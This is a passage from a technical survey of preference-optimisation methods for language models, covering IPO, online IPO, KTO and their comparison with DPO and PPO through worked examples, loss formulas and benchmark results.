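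In the main experiment, the dataset had one verdict for each pair: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. DPO learned to always choose A at every value of tau (called beta in DPO), while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference model when tau was high. Minimising the IPO loss by hand for tau = 1 gives A a probability of 45%, B 32% and C 23%. The three margins can't all reach the same target, because A's margin over C is the sum of A's margin over B and B's margin over C. With a target of 5, the loss is lowest when A's margin over B and B's margin over C are each 3.3, and A's margin over C is 6.7.

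Another experiment looked at a response, C, with no recorded wins, which is common when there are many possible responses and few comparisons. DPO reduced C's probability to zero at every setting, while IPO reduced it only gradually as the constraint weakened. However, the printed dataset seems to contain a mistake, because it has only two comparisons of A and B, with opposite results, and neither loss would change C's score.

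The last experiment had four responses, with a preference cycle among the first three. With tau at 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response, which beat each of the others 75% of the time. DPO favoured the first, which beat the second 99% of the time but usually lost to the other two. This is puzzling because DPO's exact optimum also ranks responses by average win rate if the comparisons cover all pairs equally and the reference model is uniform. That average is 69% for the fourth response and 50% for the first. The DPO result may come from the particular sample or from incomplete training.

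These experiments are small illustrations, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues leave language models to future work. Their claim that the experiments prove IPO is better suited to sampled preferences is too strong. The main experiment used each of its three comparisons about 54,000 times in training, whereas language model training typically uses each pair only a few times. A language model's responses also share parameters, so changing the probability of one affects many others.

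### Limits of a fixed target

The IPO loss has the same target for every recorded pair, whether judges would find the choice obvious or nearly arbitrary. In *Margin Adaptive DPO*, Rho (2025) argues that this exaggerates weak preferences and understates strong ones. When beta and tau are equal, IPO's target matches DPO's best margin for a reward gap of 0.5, or a preference of about 62%. By that standard, a single verdict moves the IPO policy too far on closer pairs and not far enough on clearer ones. Repeated verdicts on the same pair reduce the problem because conflicting ones partly cancel, as in the table above, but most datasets don't include repeats. Rho, an independent researcher, was proposing a rival method that uses a reward model to set the strength of each pair, which brings back a component that DPO and IPO had removed.

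The target also doesn't depend on response length. For two 300-token responses, a margin of 5 requires each chosen token to become only about 0.8% more likely and each rejected token about 0.8% less likely. For two 10-token responses, the changes are roughly 28% up and 22% down. A single tau can therefore be strict for long answers and loose for short ones, unless the developer divides the log-ratios by length.

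IPO uses a squared loss, which makes it sensitive to outliers. Xu and colleagues note that its push on a pair grows without limit as the pair's margin gets further from the target. With tau at 0.1, a pair with a margin of −30 gets seven times the push of a pair at the start of training, while DPO's weight for the same pair is less than twice its starting value. If such a pair is mislabeled, it can therefore account for much of a batch's update, even though wrong labels have only a limited effect on the final margin.

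IPO also shares a weakness with DPO. Its loss controls the gap between two responses but not the probability of either one, as Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*. IPO therefore doesn't rule out likelihood displacement, in which the probability of chosen responses falls while the loss improves.

The target also doesn't depend on how good the reference model already is. If the reference model produces the chosen response 99 times as often as the rejected one, IPO with tau at 0.1 still multiplies this ratio by about 148. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, prove under fairly mild assumptions that losses of this family, including DPO and IPO, can't improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor without moving it away from the best policy on prompts where the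 reference model is already ideal. The theorem doesn't show how large the damage is, and the damage may be small, but the result is a reason to test abilities that seemed secure before tuning.

### Online IPO and the Nash equilibrium

IPO's best policy depends on where the dataset's responses came from, because a response's win rate depends on which responses it is compared with. Suppose judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. A beats both alternatives, but if the source produces all three equally often, B has a higher win rate (60%) than A (57%) because of its results against C. With a uniform reference model and tau at 0.1, IPO's best policy then produces B 56% of the time and A 40%. It produces A most often only if C makes up less than a quarter of the source's responses.

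Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed way of sampling responses avoids such reversals for every set of preferences. They also show that these reversals don't occur if preferences grow stronger the further apart two responses are in the ranking, as they do under the Bradley-Terry model. The example doesn't meet this condition, because A beats C by less than B does.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced online IPO in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. The current policy writes both responses, so the responses being compared change as training proceeds. A separate preference model estimates the probability p that a judge would prefer one to the other. The loss adds the IPO losses for the two orders of the pair, weighted by p and 1 − p. This weighting also reduces the problem of giving every pair the same target margin. With tau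 at 0.1, the loss for a pair is lowest at a margin of 5 if p is 100%, but at 3 if p is 80%. However, training again needs a preference model and fresh sampling, which DPO and the original IPO avoid.

Calandriello and colleagues prove that the policy at which online IPO settles is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The game has two players, each of whom chooses a policy. A player gains from a high win rate against the other player's policy and pays a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. At the optimum of online IPO, the policy is the best reply to itself:

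pi(y|x) is proportional to pi_ref(y|x) × exp(win rate of y against pi / tau)

In the example with A, B and C, the policy soon produces C less often, so B loses most of its advantage. At the equilibrium for tau = 0.1, the policy produces A about 63% of the time, B 30% and C 7%. Online DPO doesn't generally have this property.

The experiments used a summarisation task, a policy with 770 million parameters and a preference model with 3 billion. PaLM 2, a larger Google model, judged the summaries. Summaries from online IPO beat those from online DPO 61% of the time, with a standard deviation of about 4 points across pairs of training runs. They beat those from ordinary reinforcement learning 79% of the time, but that comparison is less fair because the researchers fixed the reinforcement learning model after 10,000 steps and then chose the other methods' best checkpoints by how well they did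 against it. At low values of tau, IPO and DPO performed similarly. As tau rose, IPO's scores fell much faster than DPO's, as expected if IPO's constraint holds.

The same paper introduced IPO-MD, which samples responses from a blend of the policy and the reference model and performed about as well as online IPO. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) based one version of its safety training on IPO-MD, partly because IPO's bounded preferences can't overwhelm the KL term.

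Sampling from the current policy has risks when developers train in rounds, using each round's policy to generate the next round's pairs and sometimes as that round's reference model. Chen and colleagues show that cyclic preferences can make the policy oscillate if the updates are large and most responses come from the current policy. Where the preferences form a clear ranking, the same settings can drive the policy towards a single response. A target margin doesn't prevent this collapse if each round measures the margin from a new reference model. With tau at 0.1, the target margin is 5, so ten rounds that each reach it for the same pair add up to a margin of 50 from the first reference model.

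## Training on single good or bad labels with KTO

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on responses that are each labeled desirable or undesirable. The dataset doesn't need two responses to the same prompt, so it may hold a good answer to one prompt and a bad answer to another. DPO and IPO can't use such data because their losses depend on the margin between two responses to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced the method in *KTO* (2024), reasoning that good-or-bad labels are cheaper, faster to collect and more plentiful than preference pairs.

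### One label per response

Each training example consists of a prompt, a response and a label. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL's KTO code, gives an example with the prompt "The sky is", the response "blue." and the label True. Labels can come from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or from a program. *Step-KTO* (2025) describes labelling a mathematics solution by checking its final answer against the correct one, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO to train models that write code. Developers can also turn ratings into labels by choosing a cut-off. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and any lower score as a thumbs-down.

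KTO therefore doesn't need preference pairs, but developers can still use them by splitting each pair into two examples. Hugging Face's trainer does this automatically, labelling the chosen response desirable and the rejected one undesirable. The judges only said which response was better, so these labels add a claim about whether each response is good on its own. In the late-parcel example, the judge preferred the apology to the brush-off, but after the split the apology counts as desirable even though it doesn't tell the customer where the order is. If both responses in a pair are good, one of them is still labelled undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this split naive and say they used it for simplicity.

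With single labels, the quality of a response can also be confounded with the kind of prompt. Jung and colleagues give the example of a model that writes well but codes badly. Its thumbs-up data will contain mostly writing prompts and its thumbs-down data mostly coding prompts, so training may lower the probability of code in general. This can't happen with pairs, because both responses share a prompt. To counter this, Jung and colleagues give a thumbs-down example more weight the more its prompt resembles those in the thumbs-up data.

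Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, describe a similar problem. To train a model to write like a particular user, they treated that user's past writing as desirable and other people's as undesirable. But other people's writing also showed how to do the task, so plain training on these labels would have penalised skills that every user needs. Their method subtracts an estimate of this overlap from the loss.

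### What KTO takes from prospect theory

The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gambles. According to the theory, people judge an outcome z as a gain or a loss from a reference point z0:

value of a gain = (z − z0)^alpha

value of a loss = −lambda × (z0 − z)^alpha

In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments, the median alpha was 0.88 and the median lambda was 2.25. An alpha below 1 produces diminishing sensitivity, so at the median alpha, doubling a gain multiplies its value by only 1.84. A lambda above 1 produces loss aversion, and at the median lambda, a $100 loss counts 2.25 times as much as a $100 gain.

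Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, give the example of a gamble that wins $100 with a probability of 80% and loses $100 with a probability of 20%. It pays $60 on average, but most people would accept far less than $60 to give it up. With the median values, the formulas put the figure at about $30. (This leaves out another part of the theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. KTO leaves it out too.)

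KTO replaces dollars with the log-ratio, which measures how much more likely a response has become since the start of training. It also replaces the power function, which made training numerically unstable, with the sigmoid, which flattens in both directions. Two weights replace lambda: lambda_D for desirable responses and lambda_U for undesirable ones. Both are 1 by default, so standard KTO keeps the reference point and diminishing sensitivity but has no loss aversion.

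Ethayarajh and colleagues expect that people judge text differently from money, and *Humanline* also presents it as an assumption that the psychology of money applies to text. The shape of the loss came from that psychology, but the case for using the loss depends on how well the trained models perform.

### The loss for one response

For a single response, the loss is

desirable: lambda_D × (1 − sigma(beta × (log-ratio − z0)))

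undesirable: lambda_U × (1 − sigma(beta × (z0 − log-ratio)))

With both weights at 1, each loss lies between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, because the log-ratio and z0 are both zero before training.

The pair from the DPO example shows the difference from a loss based on the margin. After splitting, with beta at 0.1 and z0 at 0, the losses are:

| | Chosen response (desirable) | Rejected response (undesirable) | Total |
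|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | −1 | −6 | |
| KTO loss before training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| KTO loss after some training | 0.525 | 0.354 | 0.879 |

The total loss improves, but the chosen response becomes less likely, so its own loss rises. DPO's loss has no separate term for the chosen response's loss.

However, the penalty is small here. A policy with log-ratios of 1 and −4 has the same DPO loss and makes the chosen response more likely than before, yet its KTO total is 0.876, only 0.003 lower. Near the reference point the sigmoid is almost a straight line, so the total depends mostly on the margin. The penalty grows when both log-ratios fall further. With log-ratios of −30 and −35, the margin is still 5 and the DPO loss is still 0.474, but the KTO total is 0.982, barely lower than at the start. KTO therefore discourages likelihood displacement more than DPO does, but doesn't rule it out.

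### Estimating the reference point

In theory, z0 is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Measuring it would require sampling responses from the policy, which is slow, so the trainer uses the responses it already has. It shifts them by one place within a batch, so that the first prompt is paired with the second response, the second prompt with the third, and so on. It then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched responses and replaces a negative average with zero. If four mismatched responses have log-ratios of 2, −1, 3 and 0, z0 is 1 for all four examples in the batch. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoided the matched responses because people often pick those for being unusually good or bad, which gives them extreme log-ratios.

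A positive z0 raises the loss for desirable responses and lowers it for undesirable ones. If z0 were 2 in the worked example, the chosen response's loss would be 0.574 and the rejected one's 0.310. Suppose training only makes a polite opening more likely after every prompt. If the log-ratio of a polite, desirable response and the mismatched average both rise to 5, the response's loss is still 0.5. To lower the loss, the policy has to learn what makes this response suit this prompt.

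The trainer treats z0 as a constant when it computes the gradient, so z0 doesn't directly push the policy back towards the reference model the way the KL penalty in RLHF does. It only shifts the point from which the loss function measures gains and losses.

The estimate of z0 is biased, and small batches make it noisy. Hugging Face recommends at least four examples per step and warns that combining many small steps into a large effective batch doesn't correct a poor estimate. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the bias by noting that people also judge an answer against others they have recently seen, but this analogy doesn't show that the estimate helps training. They say that if the reference model has already been through SFT on the desirable responses, the estimate soon approaches zero, so developers can set z0 to 0 to save computation. Otherwise, they consider the estimate necessary.

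Jung and colleagues instead place the reference point halfway between the average implicit rewards of the desirable and undesirable responses. Ma and colleagues consider this midpoint less biased than KTO's estimate, but they track the two averages separately because, if one label is much more common, it can skew a joint estimate towards itself.

### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a family they call human-aware losses. A loss belongs if it subtracts a reference point from a response's implicit reward and applies a value function that never decreases to the difference. The reference point must be an average reward over some set of responses. In DPO, that set is the rejected response alone, and the value function is log sigma. They prove that the loss used in PPO also belongs. IPO doesn't seem to fit, because its loss rises again once the margin passes the target.

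An experiment compared two human-aware methods, DPO and an offline version of PPO, with two methods outside that family to test whether membership matters. The outside methods were conditional SFT, which marks each training response as good or bad and then prompts the model for good ones, and SLiC, which combines a margin loss with ordinary language modelling. On seven Pythia and Llama models, the human-aware methods did at least as well at every size, but their lead was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. Because the experiment compared only four methods, some other difference between them could explain the result.

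The offline PPO result led more directly to KTO. Offline PPO used only rewards of +1 for a chosen response and −1 for a rejected one, yet it matched DPO on every model except the largest, Llama-30B. This suggested that a good-or-bad signal alone might be enough.

Like DPO, standard KTO never samples from the policy. In the *Humanline* experiments with Llama 3 8B Instruct, training on fresh responses from the policy gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on offline responses. This held for DPO, KTO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to the same prompt against each other. Liu and colleagues closed the gap without fresh responses by updating the reference model often and limiting how far each token's probability ratio could move, but this worked only if the reference model already gave the offline responses fairly high probability.

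### The experiments with KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on models from about 1 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each model's responses against those in the SFT data. After SFT, KTO did about as well as DPO across this range. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on the three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the Pythia models showed no significant difference. Models trained with DPO alone gave much longer responses and sometimes invented whole conversations, while KTO kept the length roughly constant. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, the Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO.

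The best-known result comes from training Zephyr-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, for one pass over UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-judged responses. The table adds two tests to those introduced earlier. TyDi QA contains questions in several languages, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's chat responses to a baseline model's.

| Test | SFT | DPO | KTO | KTO, one response per prompt |
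|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| BBH | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| TyDi QA | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K and 8.5 on BBH. DPO also scored 2.2 points below the SFT model on BBH, a possible regression, but KTO had a larger drop of 5.1 points on TyDi QA. The last column shows KTO trained on only one response from each pair, which is half the data. It still beat DPO on five of the six tests and trailed by 0.2 points on MMLU.

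The GSM8K gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Every GSM8K score in this set of experiments is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests that the researchers used 200 problems rather than all 1,319 in the test. If so, the standard error is about 3.5 points for each score and about 5 points for the difference between two scores. The table also reports only one DPO setting, and Mahadik and colleagues' results show how much DPO depends on its settings. KTO's advantage on this model may therefore not carry over to other models. In Jung and colleagues' tests on Anthropic's dialogue data, KTO gained only about half as much as DPO.

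Ethayarajh and colleagues also changed parts of the loss to see which ones mattered:

| Version of KTO | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| z0 fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| Log-sigmoid value function, as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| Risk-neutral value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| No reference model, lambda_D = 1.75 | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 |

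The risk-neutral version of KTO uses the log-ratio as the value, so the value changes at the same rate however large the log-ratio gets. When preference pairs are split into single examples, this amounts to the unlikelihood objective that made Rafailov and colleagues' models degenerate. The model's BBH score collapsed to 6.1, but the AI judge preferred its chat responses more often than those of the SFT or DPO model, so testing only chat quality would have missed the drop. The low BBH score may partly reflect answers whose format exact-match scoring couldn't recognise, since the model's GSM8K score remained slightly above the SFT model's.

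Further experiments tested whether KTO depends on having both halves of each pair. The researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses before training Llama-7B, leaving one for every ten undesirable ones, and raised lambda_D to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full data. KTO can therefore work with few desirable responses, but outperforming DPO was not a demanding test at this size, because models of up to 7 billion parameters gained almost nothing from preference tuning after SFT in the paper's earlier comparison.

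One experiment used OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers, and kept only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data. Mistral-7B trained this way with KTO beat the dataset's own responses 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO trained on all the pairs. Both figures have a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so KTO's lead could be chance. With all the data, KTO reached 65%. The gap was wider when people judged a sample of 214 responses from each model, with 73% for KTO trained on all the data and 62% for DPO.

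Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because DPO learns only differences between rewards. Two sets of rewards with the same differences can imply very different values to a person with a fixed reference point. They prove that this can happen, but not that it caused the gap.

### Recommended settings

KTO's performance depends more on the learning rate than on any other setting. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's, and they recommend starting at 5e-6 with the AdamW optimiser for models of around 8 billion parameters. Hugging Face is more cautious, advising most users not to exceed 1e-6 when beta is 0.1, and to stay between 5e-7 and 5e-6 whatever the beta. A short trial that includes 1e-6 and 5e-6 would cover both recommendations. If the rate is too high, the implicit rewards of desirable and undesirable responses both fall,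 which is easy to spot because the trainer logs them separately.

A beta of 0.1 works in most cases. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest 0.01 to 0.1 if the model has already had SFT on the same data, and 0.1 to 0.5 if it is already strong. They recommend batches of 8 to 128 examples and used 32 themselves.

The recommended KTO settings also show that better chat quality can come with worse reasoning. For Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, KTO alone with beta at 0.5 scored 16.6 on AlpacaEval and 20.4 on BBH, while SFT followed by KTO with beta at 0.1 scored 13.0 and 32.4. The model's scores before tuning aren't listed, so we can't tell whether either setting caused a regression.

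For unbalanced labels, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

(lambda_D × number of desirable examples) / (lambda_U × number of undesirable examples)

lies between 1 and 1.5. Hugging Face puts the upper limit at 4/3. With 1,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, lambda_U stays at 1 and lambda_D should be between 10 and 15. With 9,000 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down, lambda_D stays at 1 and lambda_U should be between 6 and 9. The weights correct for the number of labels but not for differences between the prompts in the two groups.

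The recommended range comes from experiments, and the best ratio within it varies. Ethayarajh and colleagues got their best results with a ratio of 4:3 on one mixture of datasets and 1:1 on UltraFeedback. In *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried several weights with a modified KTO loss on 4,830 desirable and 2,143 undesirable examples. A weight of 1.5 on undesirable examples worked best, which gives a ratio of 1.5. A weight of 2 keeps the ratio within the recommended range, but accuracy on one set of factual questions fell from 37% to 32%.

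Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a ratio below 1 may suit tasks where avoiding bad output matters most, such as preventing toxic text, but they did not test this. Their Zephyr results are a reason for caution. When they halved lambda_D on balanced data, so that undesirable examples counted twice as much as desirable ones, the BBH score fell from 52.6 to 30.5.

### Examples that KTO ignores

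How strongly KTO raises or lowers a response's probability depends on how far the log-ratio is from z0. The gradient is scaled by beta, the label's weight and the factor s × (1 − s), where s = sigma(beta × (log-ratio − z0)). The table compares this last factor with DPO's weight at beta = 0.1.

| Margin (DPO) or log-ratio minus z0 (KTO) | DPO weight | KTO factor, desirable response |
|---|---|---|
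| −50 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| −30 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

DPO and KTO both give little weight to examples that the policy has already learned. DPO gives the most weight to examples where the policy has moved in the wrong direction, while KTO gives these examples less weight the further the policy has moved.

This helps when the label is wrong. If a user clicks thumbs-up on a rude answer by mistake, training on many correctly labelled examples still makes rude answers less likely, so this answer's log-ratio falls. By −30, its push is less than a fifth of what it was at the start. Under DPO, a mislabelled pair would push harder as its margin fell. KTO protects only partly, because mislabelled examples also start at full strength. *SeaPO* (2025) compared KTO and DPO on pairs in which both responses could be correct. KTO improved the model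 modestly, while DPO's results were inconsistent, which fits this explanation but doesn't isolate the cause.

KTO ignores difficult but correct examples in the same way. A sound proof in unusual notation may become less likely as the policy learns a more common style, and KTO then stops learning from it. This is more likely with long responses, because small changes per token add up. In a 300-token response, a fall of only about 10% in each token's probability gives a log-ratio of −30. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the risk of underfitting and suggest a lower beta and more passes over the data. With beta at 0.01, the factor at −30 is still 0.24, but a lower beta also gives mislabelled examples more influence.

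### When judges contradict each other

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that when judges disagree, DPO's optimal policy can favour the minority's choice. Suppose 60% of judges prefer response A to response B and 40% prefer B. With beta at 0.1, DPO's loss is lowest when A is about 58 times as likely relative to B as it was in the reference model, a log margin of about 4.1. If the reference model makes B more than 58 times as likely as A, the optimal policy still produces B more often. At 100 to 1, for example, it produces B about 1.7 times as often as A.

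The threshold is (p / (1 − p))^(1/beta), where p is the majority's share. It rises to about 21,000 to 1 for a majority of 73%, but falls to 2.25 to 1 for a majority of 60% if beta is 0.5. The condition is plausible because long responses can easily differ in probability by a factor of 58.

KTO behaves differently. After the pairs are split, A has a desirable label 60% of the time and an undesirable one 40% of the time, and B has the reverse. With both weights at 1, the expected loss is

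1 − 0.2 × (sigma(beta × (log-ratio of A − z0)) − sigma(beta × (log-ratio of B − z0)))

Raising A and lowering B always reduces this, whatever the reference model favours. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that KTO has better worst-case outcomes when feedback is contradictory.

The theorem compares DPO's final optimum with the direction of KTO's updates. DPO's updates also favour A until the margin reaches 4.1. KTO's updates become weaker but have no such stopping point. Given enough training, a KTO model would produce A almost every time, whether the majority is 51% or 99%.

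Siding with the majority is desirable if the 40% made mistakes, but not if they wanted something different. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it conflicts with many theories of fairness. The result also requires lambda_D and lambda_U to be equal. If lambda_U is more than 1.5 times lambda_D, the undesirable labels outweigh the desirable ones for both A and B, and KTO makes both less likely.

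## Choosing among DPO, IPO and KTO

DPO, IPO and KTO differ mainly in the data they accept and in how the loss behaves once the policy has learned a preference.

| | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Pairs of responses to the same prompt | Pairs of responses to the same prompt | Single responses labelled good or bad |
| What lowers the loss | A larger margin | A margin closer to 1/(2 tau) | A higher log-ratio for good responses and a lower one for bad responses, compared with z0 |
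| When the push stops | Never for a consistently labelled pair, but it fades | At the target margin, beyond which it reverses | Never, but it fades as the log-ratio moves away from z0 in either direction |
| Models per step | Policy and reference model | Policy and reference model | Policy and reference model |
| Responses per example | Two | Two | One, plus a mismatched one to estimate z0 |
| Main settings | Beta, learning rate | Tau, learning rate | Beta, learning rate, two label weights |
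| Known weakness | No limit on the margin when verdicts are unanimous | Same target for close and clear preferences; large pushes from outliers | Little learning from hard but correct examples; labels can reflect the prompt instead of the response |

KTO's data are cheaper to collect, but its training steps don't necessarily take less compute. One labelled example needs as many log-probabilities as a DPO pair, because KTO also uses a mismatched response to estimate z0. Fixing z0 at 0 halves that number.

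*SimPER* (2025) lists one method-specific setting for DPO, one for IPO and three for KTO. This count overstates the extra work of tuning KTO, because two of its settings are weights that largely follow from the numbers of good and bad examples.

IPO's setting, called beta or tau, needs checking before use because published versions of the loss differ. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) writes the loss as (beta × margin − 1)², so the target margin is 1/beta, or 10 when beta is 0.1. In the original loss, the target is 5 when tau is 0.1. The same value can therefore set a target margin twice as large in one implementation as in another.

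### Comparisons at fixed settings

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, IPO and KTO with Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), which drops the reference model and adds an SFT loss on the chosen response. They trained Mistral-7B on 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs, once after SFT and once without it. The reasoning scores below are averages of seven tests, mostly of common sense and logic.

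| Method | Reasoning, after SFT | Reasoning, no SFT | GSM8K, after SFT | GSM8K, no SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 66.1 | – | 26.8 | – |
| DPO | 68.3 | 70.6 | 30.6 | 36.0 |
| IPO | 67.2 | 70.7 | 31.3 | 19.9 |
| KTO | 68.8 | 71.1 | 34.7 | 42.2 |
| CPO | 67.0 | 69.1 | 27.9 | 34.2 |

KTO led on GSM8K in both cases. With 1,319 problems, the standard error of the difference between two scores is a little under 2 points, so leads of 4 and 6 points over DPO are probably not due to the choice of problems, though another training run could change them. The reasoning scores are much closer together. (The paper prints DPO's reasoning average after SFT as 65.6, which would put it below the SFT model, but its seven scores average 68.3.)

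Skipping SFT raised every score in the table except IPO's on GSM8K. The comparison has no scores for Mistral before any tuning, so these gains don't show that preference tuning alone improves mathematics. SFT may have weakened some ability that the runs without it left intact.

The pattern was different on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality in which GPT-4 scores answers to 160 questions from 0 to 10. DPO and IPO without SFT did worse than the SFT model, while KTO and CPO roughly matched it. In a further experiment that started from Mistral-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, IPO scored 7.60 on MT-Bench, DPO and KTO 7.51, extra SFT 7.47 and CPO 7.08. Saeidi and colleagues write that KTO came first on this test, but IPO has the highest score in their table, and gaps of 0.1 probably mean little. On GSM8K, DPO scored 33.6 in this experiment, about four points below the model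 with extra SFT, while IPO and KTO scored about 38.

Every run used a learning rate of 5e-7 and a beta (or tau) of 0.1. The best settings differ between methods, so using the same values for all of them doesn't make the comparison fair. KTO usually needs a higher learning rate than DPO, so the shared rate may have worsened its results.

The ranking also depends on the starting model. Liu and colleagues tuned four models and averaged their scores on six tests, including BBH, MATH and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify.

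| Starting model | Before preference tuning | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base with SFT | 25.4 | 26.8 | 26.5 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base with SFT | 31.9 | 33.9 | 34.4 | 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 34.9 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.6 | 38.2 | 38.2 | 37.3 |

KTO had the highest average of the three on both base models. On the two Instruct models, all three methods scored below the starting model, and KTO had no advantage. Nearly all of KTO's drop on Llama-3-8B-Instruct came from IFEval, where its score fell from 50.7 to 43.1. But the base models learned from existing UltraFeedback pairs, while the Instruct models learned from new pairs of their own responses, so the table can't separate the effect of the starting model from the effect of the data.

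### Comparisons with equal tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* tests DPO and IPO more fairly, because it searched at least six values of beta and several learning rates for each method. On Reddit summaries by Llama 3.2 3B, the AI judge preferred the DPO model's output to the reference summary 91.2% of the time and the IPO model's 91.4%, compared with 35.6% for the SFT model. With Llama 3.1 8B, DPO scored 19.0 and IPO 19.1 on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult chat prompts, compared with 2.6 for the SFT model. Preference tuning helped a great deal, but the choice between DPO and IPO made almost no difference.

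KTO wasn't among the eight methods, but a close relative called APO-Zero was. Its loss for a pair is

−sigma(beta × log-ratio of y_w) + sigma(beta × log-ratio of y_l)

Apart from a constant, APO-Zero's loss has the same form as KTO's loss for a split pair with z0 fixed at 0 and both weights at 1. APO-Zero had the highest score on the summaries, 92.6%, but with only 500 test prompts the lead could easily be due to chance. On Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 17.3, slightly below DPO, and the margins of error overlap. With Mistral 7B, it did worse than both DPO and IPO on all three chat measures. APO-Zero is an imperfect substitute for KTO, since KTO did worse with z0 fixed at 0 in Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests. Still, these results give no sign that a KTO-like loss beats a well-tuned DPO on ordinary pairs.

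The paper attributes such differences to whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss, such as DPO's or IPO's, depends only on the gap between two responses. A pointwise loss scores each response separately, so it also changes when the scores of all responses to a prompt rise or fall together. Training can then use some of the model's capacity on shifts that don't affect the ranking. With Llama 3.1 8B, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones on Arena-Hard. If the grouping made no difference, this would happen about one time in 70. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the two groups' scores overlapped, and the researchers suggest that the difference appears mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model.

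KTO can still outperform DPO and IPO on narrower tasks. *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) tested all three methods on a tutoring task with several values of beta, and KTO did best on every model when each method used its best value. DPO generally did best with a beta of 0.1 or 0.3, while KTO kept improving as beta rose, so comparing the methods at a single shared value could have ranked them differently.

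IPO was less sensitive to beta than the other methods in that experiment, but *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (2024) found it particularly sensitive. The second study tuned models that match images with text, which may explain the disagreement. It also found that the three methods performed about equally well when they had enough training data.

Chance differences between runs add to the uncertainty. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) found that DPO scored higher at lower values of beta but also varied more between runs. Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO's results also depend heavily on its settings. A new method can therefore look much better than DPO just because its inventors tuned it more carefully than DPO.

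On this evidence, the difference between DPO and IPO mostly disappears when both are tuned equally. The case for KTO is less settled. Its large leads on GSM8K come from two tests, one by Ethayarajh and colleagues and one by Saeidi and colleagues. Both tests used a Mistral-based Zephyr SFT model and UltraFeedback, so they are nearly the same experiment. Nobody in these studies searched learning rates and betas equally for all three methods on mathematics.

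### DPO against PPO

DPO's loss covers only the responses in the recorded pairs, so a policy can minimise it while mostly producing other responses. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible responses. The data favour the first response over the second, and the reference model never produces the third. A policy that produces the first response 10% of the time, the second never and the third 90% of the time still minimises the DPO loss. A policy trained with PPO would produce the first response every time, because the KL penalty for producing the third is infinite.

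Although a language model gives every possible response some probability, nearly all of these responses are missing from the training pairs, so DPO can shift probability to poor ones without increasing the loss. The example proves that this can happen, but not that it happens often.

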